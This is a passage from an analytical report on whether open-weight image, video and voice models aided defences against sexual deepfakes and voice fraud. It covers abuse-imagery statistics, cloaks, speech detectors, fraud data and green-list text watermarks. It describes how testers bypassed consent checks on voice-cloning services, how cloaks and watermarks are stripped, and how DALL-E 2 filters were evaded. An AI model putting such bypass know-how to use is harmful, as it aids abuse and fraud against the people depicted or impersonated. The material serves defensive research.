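The Act helps people who know that an image exists and where it is, but it doesn't stop anyone from making one in private. Some other laws target the tools. Since 2025, Arkansas has let its attorney general sue developers of image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, and Britain has outlawed adapting or distributing models designed to produce child abuse images. Not every European Union member state has outlawed AI-generated abuse images, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

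Hash matching is much older than these measures. Software computes a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, for each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of images that analysts have already judged illegal. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse online, was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. It runs a service, also named Take It Down, for people whose intimate images date from before they turned 18. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions, covering 273,000 images and videos. Platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove material after NCMEC notified them.

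Hash matching works on AI-generated images too, and IWF adds the realistic ones to its own hash list. But an analyst has to see an image before its hash can go on a list, so a person with a generator can keep making new pictures that won't match anything at first.

None of these protections depended on access to Stable Diffusion's weights. Openness did help the Stanford researchers, who could inspect the training data because LAION had published it. OpenAI had not released the data behind DALL-E 2, so outsiders couldn't run the same check. That is an argument for publishing datasets, which a developer can do without releasing the model's weights.

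### What the official figures count

IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 that its analysts assessed as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse under UK law, up 14% on 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If IWF counted both years in the same way, still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to 4,586. These still images made up 1% of all the abuse images on which IWF took action in 2025.

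*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in that period. That is 40% more than the 4,512 that Pandey (2026) gives for all of 2025 in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, or 38% more than the 4,586 in IWF's annual data. A fall of a third followed by a sharp rise suggests that the count depends partly on where analysts look, so the yearly changes are a poor guide to how much material people are making. The move into realistic video is too large to be explained by where analysts look.

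NCMEC counts reports, most of which come from technology companies. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The last figure is easy to misread. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of those reports after finding suspected abuse material in AI training data, and they contained nothing that police could act on. About 182,000 concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material:

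- more than 145,000 involved users who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt;
- more than 30,000 involved users who uploaded a file and tried to generate abuse material from it with text prompts;
- more than 7,000 involved users who generated or possessed such material.

Another 133,000 reports didn't contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI.

A company can report only what passes through its own systems, so pictures made at home with an open-weight model go unreported unless they later reach a platform that checks for them. NCMEC's figures therefore cover hosted services and social media better than open models, and a rise may partly reflect better monitoring. Labelling is also incomplete. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked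 only about 11,000.

A third count comes from Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get intimate images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports involving pictures that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that the figures cover every kind of editing, with or without AI.

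### Which video models people use

Because the official figures don't separate open models from hosted ones, Kamachee and colleagues looked for evidence where people share AI-generated sexual content. They started with the ten families of open-weight video models that had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. After looking at more than 50 sites and groups, they chose the few that let them count search results: six Reddit forums, Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models. They searched for each model's name and counted the sexual and non-sexual results.

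A model family's sexual share is its percentage of all the sexual results across the ten families, and its ordinary share is its percentage of all the ordinary results. If a family's sexual share is much larger than its ordinary share, people favour it for sexual content. The table gives the sexual share, with the ordinary share in brackets, for the four families that the researchers single out.

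| Model family | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% (15.8%) | 62.0% (41.2%) | 94.1% (90.6%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% (24.0%) | 7.8% (8.8%) | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% (8.7%) | 15.9% (23.7%) | 4.9% (3.3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (10.9%) | 5.9% (2.5%) | 1.0% (6.1%) |

Sexual content is concentrated in a few models. Alibaba's Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion account for 86% of the sexual results on Reddit. The claim that all four model families are used disproportionately for sexual content is weaker, because HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each account for a larger share of sexual content than of ordinary content in only one of the three columns. Wan accounts for 94% of sexual videos on Civitai, but this mostly reflects its popularity there, since it also accounts for 91% of the ordinary ones.

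The method also uses all sexual content as a proxy for non-consensual images, because the researchers couldn't lawfully or ethically search for those images. This assumes that the two are correlated, but some of the content shows cartoon characters or people who don't exist. Search results measure how often people mention or share a model, not how often they use it. Because the ten families were all open by design, the shares can't show how much abuse comes from hosted models.

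### Two hosted models

DALL-E 2 is the best evidence that hosting a model can limit sexual deepfakes. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of its training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the generated images, required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people. The comparison with Stable Diffusion is imperfect because DALL-E 2 had a limited number of users in its first months, and from August people who wanted such images could make them more easily with Stable Diffusion.

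Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a counterexample. xAI had deliberately allowed Grok's video generator to produce sexual content, but Grok didn't stand out in the data Kamachee and colleagues collected in November 2025. It accounted for 12.7% of sexual discussions in their Reddit sample, with 0.58 sexual results for every ordinary one, compared with 1.39 for Wan. In late December, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women into sexual images. At the peak, it produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour, by one researcher's count on 8 January 2026.

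Grok's users didn't need to install anything or have a powerful computer, and they could make the images on the same network where the photographs and the audience already were. A hosted model without adequate controls can therefore make abuse easier than an open one does, but its owner can change the rules for everyone at once if it chooses to. X restricted some of the images after a public outcry, although NBC News reported that Grok would still make them. Stability AI could not have restricted copies of Stable Diffusion that were already on people's computers.

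### Why a perfect detector would not undo the harm

A sexual deepfake can do harm without fooling anyone. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would therefore help less against it than against a forged news photograph, which works only if people believe it. Visitors to a site that offers fake nudes know what they are looking at. Teenagers who pass round a fake nude of a classmate often know it is fake too, and the classmate is still humiliated. NCMEC has seen offenders make an explicit image of a child who refused to send one, then use it as blackmail. The threat works because the child fears that others will see the picture, and labelling it "AI-generated" would not remove that fear.

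A detector also can't establish whether the person in a picture consented, which is what a moderator needs to know. It can identify whether the picture was generated, but both real and generated images can be consensual or non-consensual.

Detection still has some use in police work. Investigators who know an image is synthetic can prioritise cases where a child may be in danger now. A reliable detector would also help against what IWF calls the "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence of abuse came from an AI model. IWF's analysts say they often recognise synthetic material only because they know the victim whose likeness it uses.

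### Cloaks computed from open weights

One kind of protection, the cloak, did depend on open weights. A cloak is a change to a photograph or artwork, too slight for people to notice easily, that makes an AI model misread it. In February 2023, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a cloak called PhotoGuard in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. PhotoGuard is meant to stop people from using an image generator to alter someone else's photographs.

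Stable Diffusion edits a photograph by first compressing it with its encoder. PhotoGuard's simpler version looks for a small change that leads the encoder astray. If *x* is the photograph, *E* the encoder and *t* an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey one, the software looks for the change *δ* that minimises

‖*E*(*x* + *δ*) − *E*(*t*)‖²,

while keeping the change to each pixel below a small limit. It does this in steps, each time calculating how the encoder's output would respond to a slight change in every pixel and adjusting the pixels accordingly. To a person, the result looks like the original photograph. To the model it resembles the grey picture, so the edited image comes out unrealistic. A second version applies the same idea to the whole editing process, which works better but takes far more computing. Both need the model's weights, because the calculation runs backwards through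 the network.

Glaze and Nightshade, from a team at the University of Chicago, are tools for protecting artists. Glaze, which artists could download from March 2023, alters the style that a model detects in an artwork, so that a model trained on it learns to imitate the wrong style. In the team's tests, artists judged that it disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time. Nightshade alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns false associations. Fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL produced for a particular prompt. Neither tool was designed to prevent sexual deepfakes, but they show that open weights led, within about seven months, to a defensive tool that people could use.

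The protection has not lasted well. In 2024 Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, and found that ordinary, freely available image processing could defeat all three. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, which recognises pictures treated with Nightshade and removes most of the protection. People must apply a cloak before they post a picture, and it then has to work against every model released afterwards, because an abuser can save the picture and wait for a better tool. A cloak also does nothing for photographs posted before it existed.

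The PhotoGuard paper recognised part of this problem. It proposed that model developers, rather than the people in the photographs, should be responsible for keeping cloaks effective against new models. A developer could do this for a hosted model too.

### Safeguards before release

A developer can also try to release a model that is bad at making sexual images, usually by removing such images from the training data. Users can't easily add an ability that the model never learned, whereas they can switch off a separate filter.

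Stability AI's releases offer a rough test of filtering training data. The company removed adult content from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, but appears to have included it again for the successor, SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images made with each generation and found 128 for version 2, compared with more than 179,000 for version 1 and 300,000 for SDXL. Civitai also hosted 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 and 186 of version 2.

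Most of that difference probably comes from version 2's general unpopularity. The reported ratios imply about 76,000 ordinary variants of version 1 and about 930 of version 2. Sexual variants were 200 times rarer for version 2, but ordinary ones were also about 80 times rarer, so the ratio of sexual to ordinary variants fell by a little more than half. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce sexual content, which suggests that the filter worked. But they could keep using version 1, so the comparison doesn't show that people made fewer sexual images overall.

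The standard objection to safeguards is that anyone with the weights can undo them. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough further training will teach a filtered model to make sexual images, but argue that each extra step deters some people, especially since many who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare this effect to online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the material.

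The comparison holds only if each abuser has to retrain a model, but most can download one that someone else has retrained. The obstacle then depends on whether sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face remove these models. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for terms often associated with sexual deepfakes and found more than 29,000 models. Some of the terms also have innocent uses, so the number of abusive models is probably much lower.

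Researchers are also trying to make retraining harder. One method that Kamachee and colleagues cite suppresses a model's ability to make sexual images and withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining, though most such methods are easier to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of technical knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. It isn't obvious whether sexual imagery is more like a technical field or a simpler tendency. A model that can draw people convincingly already has much of what it needs to make sexual images, and the ability to make consensual ones is almost the same as the ability to make abusive ones.

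Few developers seem to have tried to prevent sexual deepfakes. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten video model families and found no mention of a staged release or of steps taken after training to suppress the models' ability to generate sexual content. Alibaba's report has one sentence on filtering Wan's training data, but the filtering evidently didn't stop people from using Wan heavily for sexual content. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

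## Have open voice-cloning models led to working defences against voice fraud?

They have, but only to a limited extent. Open speech models have given researchers much of the material they use to train detectors of cloned voices, but those detectors still do badly on recent recordings from social media. The protections that banks and telephone companies use mostly check the payment or the caller's number, and building them didn't require a cloning model. The main official statistics don't count the frauds that involve a cloned voice, so it is also hard to measure how well any of these defences work.

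### Cloning a voice from a few seconds

A voice-cloning model learns from many hours of transcribed speech by many people. From these recordings it learns how people pronounce text and how one voice differs from another. A typical system then clones a new voice as follows:

1. It converts a short recording of the person into numbers that represent qualities such as pitch, timbre and accent.
2. Given a new text, it predicts how that voice would say it, usually in a compressed form.
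3. A further network, called a vocoder, turns the compressed form into sound.

A voice-cloning model has already learned the general patterns of speech, so it can copy a new person's voice without being retrained. A few seconds of audio can be enough to capture what is distinctive about that voice. A related technique, voice conversion, changes the voice in a recording while keeping the words.

Criminals were using synthetic voices before today's leading open models existed. The telephone fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive took place in 2019. *MLAAD* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 Forbes report of a $35 million bank theft in which fraudsters cloned a company director's voice. Today's leading open models therefore didn't start this kind of fraud, though they may have made it more common.

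### How long did withholding delay public tools?

In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that clones a voice from one 15-second recording. According to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company used the model for the preset voices in ChatGPT and began testing cloning privately with a few partners in late 2023. The partners had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI monitored their use and watermarked the audio. In March 2024 it announced the model but decided not to release it widely.

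The public could already clone voices with other tools before OpenAI announced Voice Engine. The start-up ElevenLabs opened a hosted cloning service in January 2023. In September 2023 another small company, Coqui, published the weights of XTTS, which can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. This open-weight substitute came out less than a year after OpenAI developed Voice Engine and six months before the company announced it.

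In June 2024 Microsoft presented VALL-E 2, which it described as a research project and said it had no plans to release. Four months later, academic researchers published F5-TTS, an open-weight voice-cloning model. Microsoft released an open speech model, VibeVoice, in August 2025. It took down the code the next month because people were using it in ways the company had not intended, but copies remained in circulation. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, released with open weights in January 2026, can clone a voice from about three seconds of audio.

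These dates measure the delay accurately only if the open models were as good as the withheld ones, which is uncertain. If Voice Engine was much more convincing than XTTS, withholding it caused a longer delay than the dates suggest. But a criminal may not need the best model. Someone pretending to be a frightened grandchild on a bad phone line has to sound convincing for only a minute or two, and a somewhat worse model could be good enough for that.

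OpenAI used its March 2024 announcement to urge banks to phase out voice recognition for access to customer accounts. This was good advice, but OpenAI could have given it in late 2022 without releasing anything. By March 2024, hosted and open alternatives to OpenAI's model had already made the change urgent.

### Hosted services with few safeguards

Hosting a model protects people only if the operator checks what users do with it. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, assessed six hosted voice-cloning products. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

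Testers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required users only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI asked for a live recording rather than an uploaded file, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer.

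Descript had the strongest check, which required the speaker to read out a consent statement. IT Brew describes the check as easy to bypass, while NBC Miami calls it somewhat effective and hard to fake except with a clone from another service. Both may be right, because four other services asked only for a declaration, so it would not have been difficult to get a clone that could pass Descript's check.

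The test used one colleague's voice and covered only the checks a user meets before cloning it, not later controls such as closing accounts. Some of the services may also have tightened their checks since March 2025. But open release has to be compared with hosted services as they actually operate. At the time of the test, a fraudster could clone a voice on a commercial website more easily than they could install an open model.

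### What researchers built from open speech models

A speech detector works much like an image detector. Some detectors analyse the sound wave directly. Others first convert it into a form such as a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. Many recent detectors take their input from a large model that has already learned general features of speech.

Researchers were working on ways to detect fake speech well before voice cloning became easy. ASVspoof, a series of public detection contests, began in 2015 with recordings from ten synthesis systems. For the fifth edition, in 2024, the organisers asked volunteers to create the fakes and test them against stand-in detectors, so that the contest would include attacks designed to avoid detection (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*).

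The real speech and the texts in the ASVspoof 5 challenge come from English audiobooks. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) reports that contestants trained their detectors on eight kinds of attack, tuned them on eight more, and faced sixteen in the final test. The training set has 400 speakers and the tuning set 785. Some of the final attacks add noise designed to confuse a detector. The attacks greatly weakened the organisers' baseline detectors, but the contestants' systems did much better.

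ASVspoof 5 is only weak evidence for openness, because a volunteer can contribute recordings from a model without publishing its weights. MLAAD depends on open models much more directly. Müller and colleagues built this collection of synthetic speech from models on Hugging Face and from Coqui's library, in four steps:

1. For each model and language, they choose 1,000 clips at random from a collection of audiobooks, speeches and interviews.
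2. They take the text of each clip and translate it if the collection has no recordings in the language they need.
3. They have the model speak the text. If it can imitate different speakers, they give it a real recording to copy.
4. They publish the result with a record of the model, the text and, in recent versions, the speaker.

The first version came out in January 2024, four months after XTTS, with 21 models and 22 languages. The eleventh, from September 2026, has 205 models, 54 languages and more than 1,150 hours of speech. The team added 65 models between January and September of that year. Some of the models cannot clone a voice and can only produce the voice they were trained on.

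Müller and colleagues tested the first version of MLAAD by training three types of detector on it and on three older collections, then measuring their accuracy on eight sets of recordings. Training on MLAAD gave the best result on four of the sets, and training on ASVspoof's 2019 collection gave the best result on the other four. A detector trained on the ASVspoof material did very well on one test set but little better than chance on another, with 51% accuracy. The two collections seem to complement each other, so a defender would benefit from training on both. The team expects later versions of MLAAD to work much better but has not repeated the experiment with them.

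As with images, most of this work required generated samples, not model weights. A team could have paid hosted services for the same thousand clips per language, if the services' terms allowed it. Open models made it practical to do this for 205 models and to give the results away. They also created part of the need for detectors, which have to recognise speech from all 205.

### Results on newer recordings

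In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach tested how well such training carries over to social media. They compared five detectors, all trained on ASVspoof 5, on three test sets. These were the contest's final test; In-the-Wild, a 2022 collection of celebrity recordings; and SocialDF, a 2025 collection taken mostly from Instagram. The table gives equal error rates in per cent, where lower is better and 50 is chance.

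| Detector | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | SocialDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nes2Net | 5.9 | 13.7 | 43.8 |
| AASIST with Wav2Vec2 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 37.9 |
| AASIST | 25.3 | 26.1 | 38.9 |
| Whisper-based | 25.9 | 22.9 | 49.3 |
| RawNet3 | 38.8 | 62.1 | 50.2 |

The best detector misclassified about 6% of the recordings in the contest's test, even though the test included fakes from generators that were not in the training data. On SocialDF, the lowest error rate was nearly 38%. Schäfer and Steinebach suggest that SocialDF contains newer fakes, and that social media compression and processing may hide traces of synthesis. Free audio detectors did similarly badly on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*.

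SocialDF may also make the detectors look worse than they are. The researchers extracted the speech from fake videos. A video with a swapped face can contain genuine speech, so the detectors may have been right about some of the clips they appeared to miss. The researchers also used software to separate speech from music, which may have altered the sound.

Two rows of the table compare AASIST, a small classifier, with and without input from Wav2Vec 2.0, an open-weight model that has learned from a large amount of speech but can't clone a voice. Adding Wav2Vec 2.0 reduced the error rate from 25.3% to 7.4% on ASVspoof 5 and from 26.1% to 10.6% on In-the-Wild, though it hardly helped on SocialDF. The choice of model matters, because the detector built on Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight model for transcribing speech, did no better than plain AASIST on ASVspoof 5. As with images, an open model that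 only analyses its input helped defenders a lot on some tests without giving fraudsters a cloning tool.

Equal error rates also overstate how well detectors would work in practice, because researchers find the right threshold using the test labels, while a bank has to set it in advance. Schäfer and Steinebach therefore compared F1 scores at several preset thresholds. On In-the-Wild, the F1 of AASIST with Wav2Vec2 fell from 91% to 65% when the threshold was a 50% probability. The first figure seems to cover only real recordings, and the second seems to average over real and fake ones. Calculated the second way, the starting figure would be about 89%, so the fall is still large. A threshold chosen carefully on ASVspoof 5 avoided nearly all of it, with an F1 of 88%. On whole recordings from SocialDF, all three detectors tested labelled every item genuine at the 50% threshold.

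### Listening to a telephone call

Fake speech is harder to detect in a telephone call than in a good recording, because the network carries a narrower range of frequencies and compresses the sound, which can remove the traces that a detector relies on. Researchers try to prepare for this by compressing the speech in their datasets. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) describes how the organisers of ASVspoof 5 passed both real and fake speech through various kinds of compression. Müller and colleagues did the same to a fifth of their training samples, and two of the formats they used are standard on telephone networks.

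A detector on a live call must also decide quickly. The five detectors in Schäfer and Steinebach's test process about four seconds of audio at a time. With only the first four seconds of each SocialDF recording, the lowest error rate among them was 47.9%, close to chance. It fell to 37.9% when the researchers averaged the scores over the whole recording. A detector that waits for more speech will be more accurate, but by then the victim may already have agreed to pay.

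The rarity of fakes matters even more for phone calls than for a social media feed. Suppose that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and that a detector works as well on the telephone as the best one did on ASVspoof 5. It would catch 94% of the clones but also flag 5.9% of the genuine calls, so only about one flag in 630 would be correct. People would soon ignore the warnings. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one genuine call in 10,000.

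TrueMedia.org was probably the first detection service with a clear user base to accept audio. Journalists began using it in April 2024, seven months after the release of XTTS. That is a short defence lag, but the service only helps people who check recordings after the event, so it does not protect someone answering a phone call.

### Noise that protects a recording

Another defence tries to stop the cloning itself. Like the cloaks for photographs, it adds a little noise to a recording before anyone posts it. A listener hardly notices, but a cloning model extracts the wrong voice. A well-known example is AntiFake, which researchers at Washington University in St. Louis presented in 2023. Open release has contributed to such tools, since their designers calculate the noise using cloning models whose weights they have.

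Other researchers have since shown that cleaning up a protected recording can remove much of the protection. Like the cloaks, the noise also has to withstand later models and can't protect recordings that are already online. It also doesn't help if the fraudster rings the person and records the conversation.

### What the fraud figures count

Official fraud figures are large, but very little of what they count is known to involve a cloned voice. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints labelled "AI related" that the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The label means only that the complaint mentions AI, so it covers chatbots that write messages and faked videos of celebrities as well as cloned voices. The FBI did not use the label in its figures for 2023 and 2024, so the figures can't show a trend.

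This table compares the losses in AI-related complaints with all reported losses for the same kind of crime.

| Kind of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
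| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, and the FBI says these criminals use AI mainly to converse with large numbers of victims and to create fake endorsements. Cloned voices matter more in "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to these in 2025. That figure may include losses to callers who used no AI, because the trick is older than voice cloning. But victims who never realised that the voice was artificial wouldn't mention AI, so the real losses could be much higher.

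The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, publishes larger totals. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the agency received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. Its database includes the FBI's complaints, so adding the two sets of figures together would count those complaints twice. Most victims don't appear in either set. The testimony cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

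The $3.5 billion includes losses from scams that don't need voice cloning, so it doesn't measure voice-cloning fraud. The FTC has pointed out that some of the costliest imposter scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. A criminal who pretends to work for a bank doesn't need to clone a voice, because the victim doesn't know what the bank's employees sound like. Cloning is useful only when the victim would recognise the voice, such as that of a relative, a manager or a famous person.

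British figures are more detailed, but they don't separate cloned voices from other methods either. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking industry's trade association, divides frauds in which victims make the payment themselves into eight types. The closest to voice cloning is "CEO fraud", in which someone impersonates a senior executive to get an urgent payment. Losses from it fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million, while cloning tools were improving. This is some evidence against a surge in fraud using executives' cloned voices. But the total comes from only 197 cases, so a few large thefts could reverse the trend, and UK Finance describes the typical case as an email.

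The association also reports that the share of losses from frauds that began with a call or text message fell from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025. But the share from frauds of unknown origin rose from 4% to 24% over the same period, so the fall may partly reflect poorer records.

### Defences that check the payment

Banks have had more success with checks on where money is going. When someone in Britain sets up a transfer, the bank compares the name they typed with the name on the receiving account and may show a warning. The check doesn't involve the voice, so it works however good the clone is. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payment are the likely reason. It is campaigning for technology and telephone companies to bear more of the cost of fraud, so it has an interest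 in presenting banks as effective, but the fall is large and steady.

Some of the crime has probably moved elsewhere. Losses to investment fraud rose by 40% in 2025, and total losses from payments that victims made themselves rose by 19%. Name checks help little against investment fraud, because the victim intends to pay the account the criminal controls.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many fraud victims for transfers of up to £85,000 between British accounts. The rule applies to individuals, very small businesses and charities. In its first year, banks repaid 88% of the losses it covered. Liability gives banks a reason to invest in prevention whether or not a criminal used AI. The rule does less for companies. Victims of CEO fraud, who are mostly businesses, got back 20% of their losses in 2025, compared with 80% for people deceived by someone posing as a police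 officer or bank employee. Many people also don't know their rights. In a survey by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2025), about half of the victims who got no money back hadn't tried, and few people were confident that they had heard of the new policy.

Delay is another simple protection, because these frauds depend on urgency. British banks can now hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. In the United States, the FBI asks banks to freeze money after a victim reports a theft. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. A freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025 the FBI got a bank to freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. The following month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the problem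 and asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the payment.

None of these defences needed an open cloning model, and most would exist if nobody had ever cloned a voice.

### Defences that check the caller

The cheapest defence against a cloned voice is to hang up and ring the person back on a number one already has, because the criminal usually can't answer the real person's telephone. Families can also agree on a secret word, and companies can require a second employee to confirm a large payment. These precautions are free and don't depend on the quality of the clone. Their weakness is that distress scams try to frighten people, and frightened people forget these precautions.

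Bank staff can sometimes interrupt a fraud in person. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, they call the police when they suspect that a customer is acting under a criminal's influence. The scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and, by UK Finance's count, prevented £58.8 million in losses.

Two American measures against phone fraud don't involve listening to the call. Carriers attach a digital signature to many calls, which lets the receiving network verify that the caller is entitled to use the displayed number. This makes it harder to fake a call from a relative's phone, but it doesn't stop a criminal who calls from their own legitimate number and claims to have borrowed someone's phone. The FTC also works with the industry to trace illegal calls to the companies that let them into the American network, and has sent warning letters to more than 30 of these companies.

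Banks that use a customer's voice as a password have a different problem, because cloning attacks the defence itself. OpenAI advises them to stop using voices this way. They could instead add a detector, and part of ASVspoof 5 tests systems that must both recognise the right speaker and reject a fake. Detectors are better suited to a bank's call centre than to a private telephone, because the bank controls the equipment and can ask for another proof of identity when a call is flagged. A false alarm then delays a genuine customer only briefly. Open models do contribute something here by supplying varied fakes for training detectors, although a company could also buy samples from hosted services.

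Many commercial fraud-detection products don't analyse voices. BioCatch, for example, sells banks software that looks for unusual patterns in how customers use their accounts. The company reports that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025, though this is a vendor's figure and covers scams of every kind. The method has an advantage over speech detectors because a customer who is following a stranger's instructions may behave oddly however convincing the caller's voice is.

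## Can a watermark survive when the model's weights are public?

A watermark can survive a good deal of editing of the content, but it is much less likely to survive when the user controls the model. Developers of open-weight models have mostly shipped watermarks as separate software, which a user can leave out. Researchers have also trained watermarks into the weights. Users can't leave these out, but the marks weaken when they compress, combine or retrain the model, as they routinely do with open models.

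A watermark's designer chooses the signal, and so can calculate how often it would turn up by chance and set a very low false alarm rate. This is a watermark's main advantage over a detector that looks for accidental traces of generation.

### Where the mark goes in

The simplest method is to mark content after the model generates it. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, its script passed each picture to a separate program that hid a short identifier in the pixels. Chatterbox, an open-weight speech model that Resemble AI released in 2025, also marks each clip after generating it. People who run these models on their own computers can skip the marking program. Someone who uses a different interface may skip it without knowing it existed.

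Other methods, including most text watermarks, add the mark during sampling, when software picks each word using the model's probabilities. The developer of a hosted model does the sampling for all users. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic will mark the text of future Claude models this way, without hidden characters or information that identifies the user. Users of an open-weight model do the sampling themselves and can use ordinary software that adds no mark.

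A developer can also train the model to produce watermarked content no matter what software runs it. To get content without the watermark, a user has to change either the weights or the content itself.

### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known text watermark, the green list. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, the software does the following:

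1. It gets a score from the model for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It feeds the preceding tokens and a secret key into a random number generator, which colours a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary green.
3. It adds a bonus *δ* to the score of every green token, then picks a token in the usual way.

A bonus of 2 multiplies each green token's probability relative to the non-green tokens by about 7.4. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and all tokens start out equally likely, about 71% of the chosen tokens will be green. The watermark is weak in predictable text, such as a famous quotation, because the bonus changes almost nothing when one token is nearly certain.

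Anyone with the key can check a text without having the model, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. The checker works out the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens and *g* of them are green, the test score is

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

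With *γ* = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the checker finds 100, *z* is about 8.2, which would happen by chance in far fewer than one in a billion texts. If it finds only 60, perhaps because someone has rewritten most of the text, *z* is about 1.6. Roughly one unmarked text in twenty scores that high, so the result is very weak evidence of a watermark. A threshold of *z* = 4 requires at least 75 green tokens.

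A longer text can make up for a weaker mark. Reaching *z* = 4 takes 48 tokens if half of them are green, but 1,200 if only 30% are. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, people paraphrased marked texts, and detecting the mark then took about 800 tokens on average, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. A developer can also strengthen the mark in short texts by choosing a smaller green list and a larger bonus, but this makes the writing worse.

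*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also points out that the *z*-score is imprecise and produces more false alarms than expected. In the example above, the usual bell-curve approximation gives about a 2 in 100,000 chance that an unmarked text has 75 or more green tokens, while an exact calculation gives about 6 in 100,000. A service that checks millions of texts a day would notice the difference.

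### Marks trained into an image model

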